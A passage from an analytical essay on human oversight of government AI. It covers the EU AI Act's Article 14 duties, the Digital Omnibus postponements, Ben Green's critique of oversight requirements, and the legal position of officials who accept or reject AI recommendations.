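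Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards report that British ministers tested generative AI for analysing consultation responses and drafting answers to parliamentary questions. Using AI in these ways can affect the reasons for a rule even if people write every word of it. If 4,000 residents object to a street closure and one points out that ambulances use the street, a summary that omits her comment could cause the council to overlook ambulance access.

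In the documented cases, including Kazakhstan's, people still chose the policies, so judges have rarely had to decide how to treat a measure whose only known support is a model's prediction.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The AI Act also requires human oversight. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with more safeguards where the risks are greater. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The fourth paragraph of Article 14 lists what these people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

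| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Difficulty with a counterintuitive recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | A brilliant recommendation can look like an anomaly |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | People also reject good advice, and the clause has no matching warning about that |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The explanation supplied may not be faithful |
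| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The overseer gets no test for when to do so |
| (e) | Stop the system safely | Stopping it doesn't rebuild a demolished estate |

Clause (a) concerns understanding the system rather than a particular measure. An overseer might know that a benefits model is unreliable for self-employed people without knowing why it has flagged a particular baker. The list doesn't require her to reject a recommendation she can't explain.

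For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, a further paragraph generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That works for a face because both people can look at the photographs. A second check would not help with a traffic measure if both officials shared the same mistaken intuition about traffic, because they would confirm each other's error.

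The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

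The Omnibus also weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to help staff develop that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* concludes that the Act's core obligations are otherwise intact.

Most of the measures considered so far would probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes choosing who gets into a school and who receives a benefit, but not setting school start times, designing a tax schedule or drafting a bill. A city that let an AI system change its tax rates might have fewer oversight duties under the Act than one that used AI to check a single family's housing benefit.

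### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people can't provide the oversight these rules expect of them. He examined 41 policies from various countries. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches makes people good at catching an algorithm's mistakes.

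Some of his evidence comes from experiments he ran with Yiling Chen, in which people predicted, with an algorithm's help, whether defendants would break the terms of their release or borrowers would default. They did better than people without help but worse than the algorithm alone, and they were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. Overrides can also be biased. In Kentucky, judges received a risk score with a recommendation about whether to release defendants without cash bail. Alex Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

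Green thinks oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed system seem safe. They also shift blame onto the person doing the oversight. If an agency gives a caseworker three minutes per file and a score she can't question, she becomes responsible for errors that the agency and its supplier made likely. Bell has a similar doubt about overrides, because an official who doesn't know how much weight the algorithm gave a fact can't tell whether to give it more.

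More recent research mostly supports Green. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. An overseer facing a strange policy usually doesn't know whether she or the AI is the better judge. In an experiment by the European Commission's research service, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one.

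Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. An agency that relied on caseworkers to catch errors would have to insert known errors into test files and count how many the caseworkers found.

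### What defenders of oversight can say

People sometimes catch errors that nobody has told them about. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. They report that the staff, who didn't know about the fault, were less likely to follow the wrong scores. The staff had other information, including what the caller had said. The people who caught the asthma rule also knew something that was not in the data.

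Green's evidence also comes mainly from people who judge one case after another. A council deciding whether to close a street makes one decision and can spend months on it. It can commission a trial closure, question the engineers and invite opponents to look for flaws, none of which a judge can do during a short bail hearing. The experiments are therefore a weaker guide to how well councils would oversee AI, though this doesn't show that councils do it well.

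Green's alternative also depends on people, because officials have to assess the evidence and the public has to approve the system, and voters underestimate how much others will change their behaviour. Still, his proposal suits general measures well. It resembles what American agencies must already do under *State Farm*, except that they would have to justify their choice of tool as well as the rule. For thousands of quick decisions about individuals, his criticism seems right unless an agency can show from its own tests that its overseers catch errors.

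### What the overseer may do

An official can usually reject an AI system's proposal without explanation, because the system has no right to an answer. If a citizen formally asks an American federal agency to make the same rule, the agency must briefly explain a refusal, and courts review such refusals lightly. The agency must give full reasons to adopt the rule or to repeal it later, as the court held in *State Farm*, a case about a repeal by the road safety agency. The law therefore favours whatever is already in place, and an official who rejects a good counterintuitive measure runs much less legal risk than one who adopts it.

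An official may follow an AI system's advice, but she can't hand over her decision to it. English courts can overturn a decision if an official applied a fixed policy and refused to consider whether a case deserved an exception. An official who approved everything a system recommended could be challenged on similar grounds. If the system makes decisions about individuals, the official may also owe them an explanation of what it did with their data.

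She can lawfully act on a proposal she doesn't understand, provided she has the power to run a trial and the measure can be undone. She can openly give a true reason that a judge can follow: the model predicts that the closure will shorten journeys, nobody knows why, and the council will close the street for a month to test the prediction.
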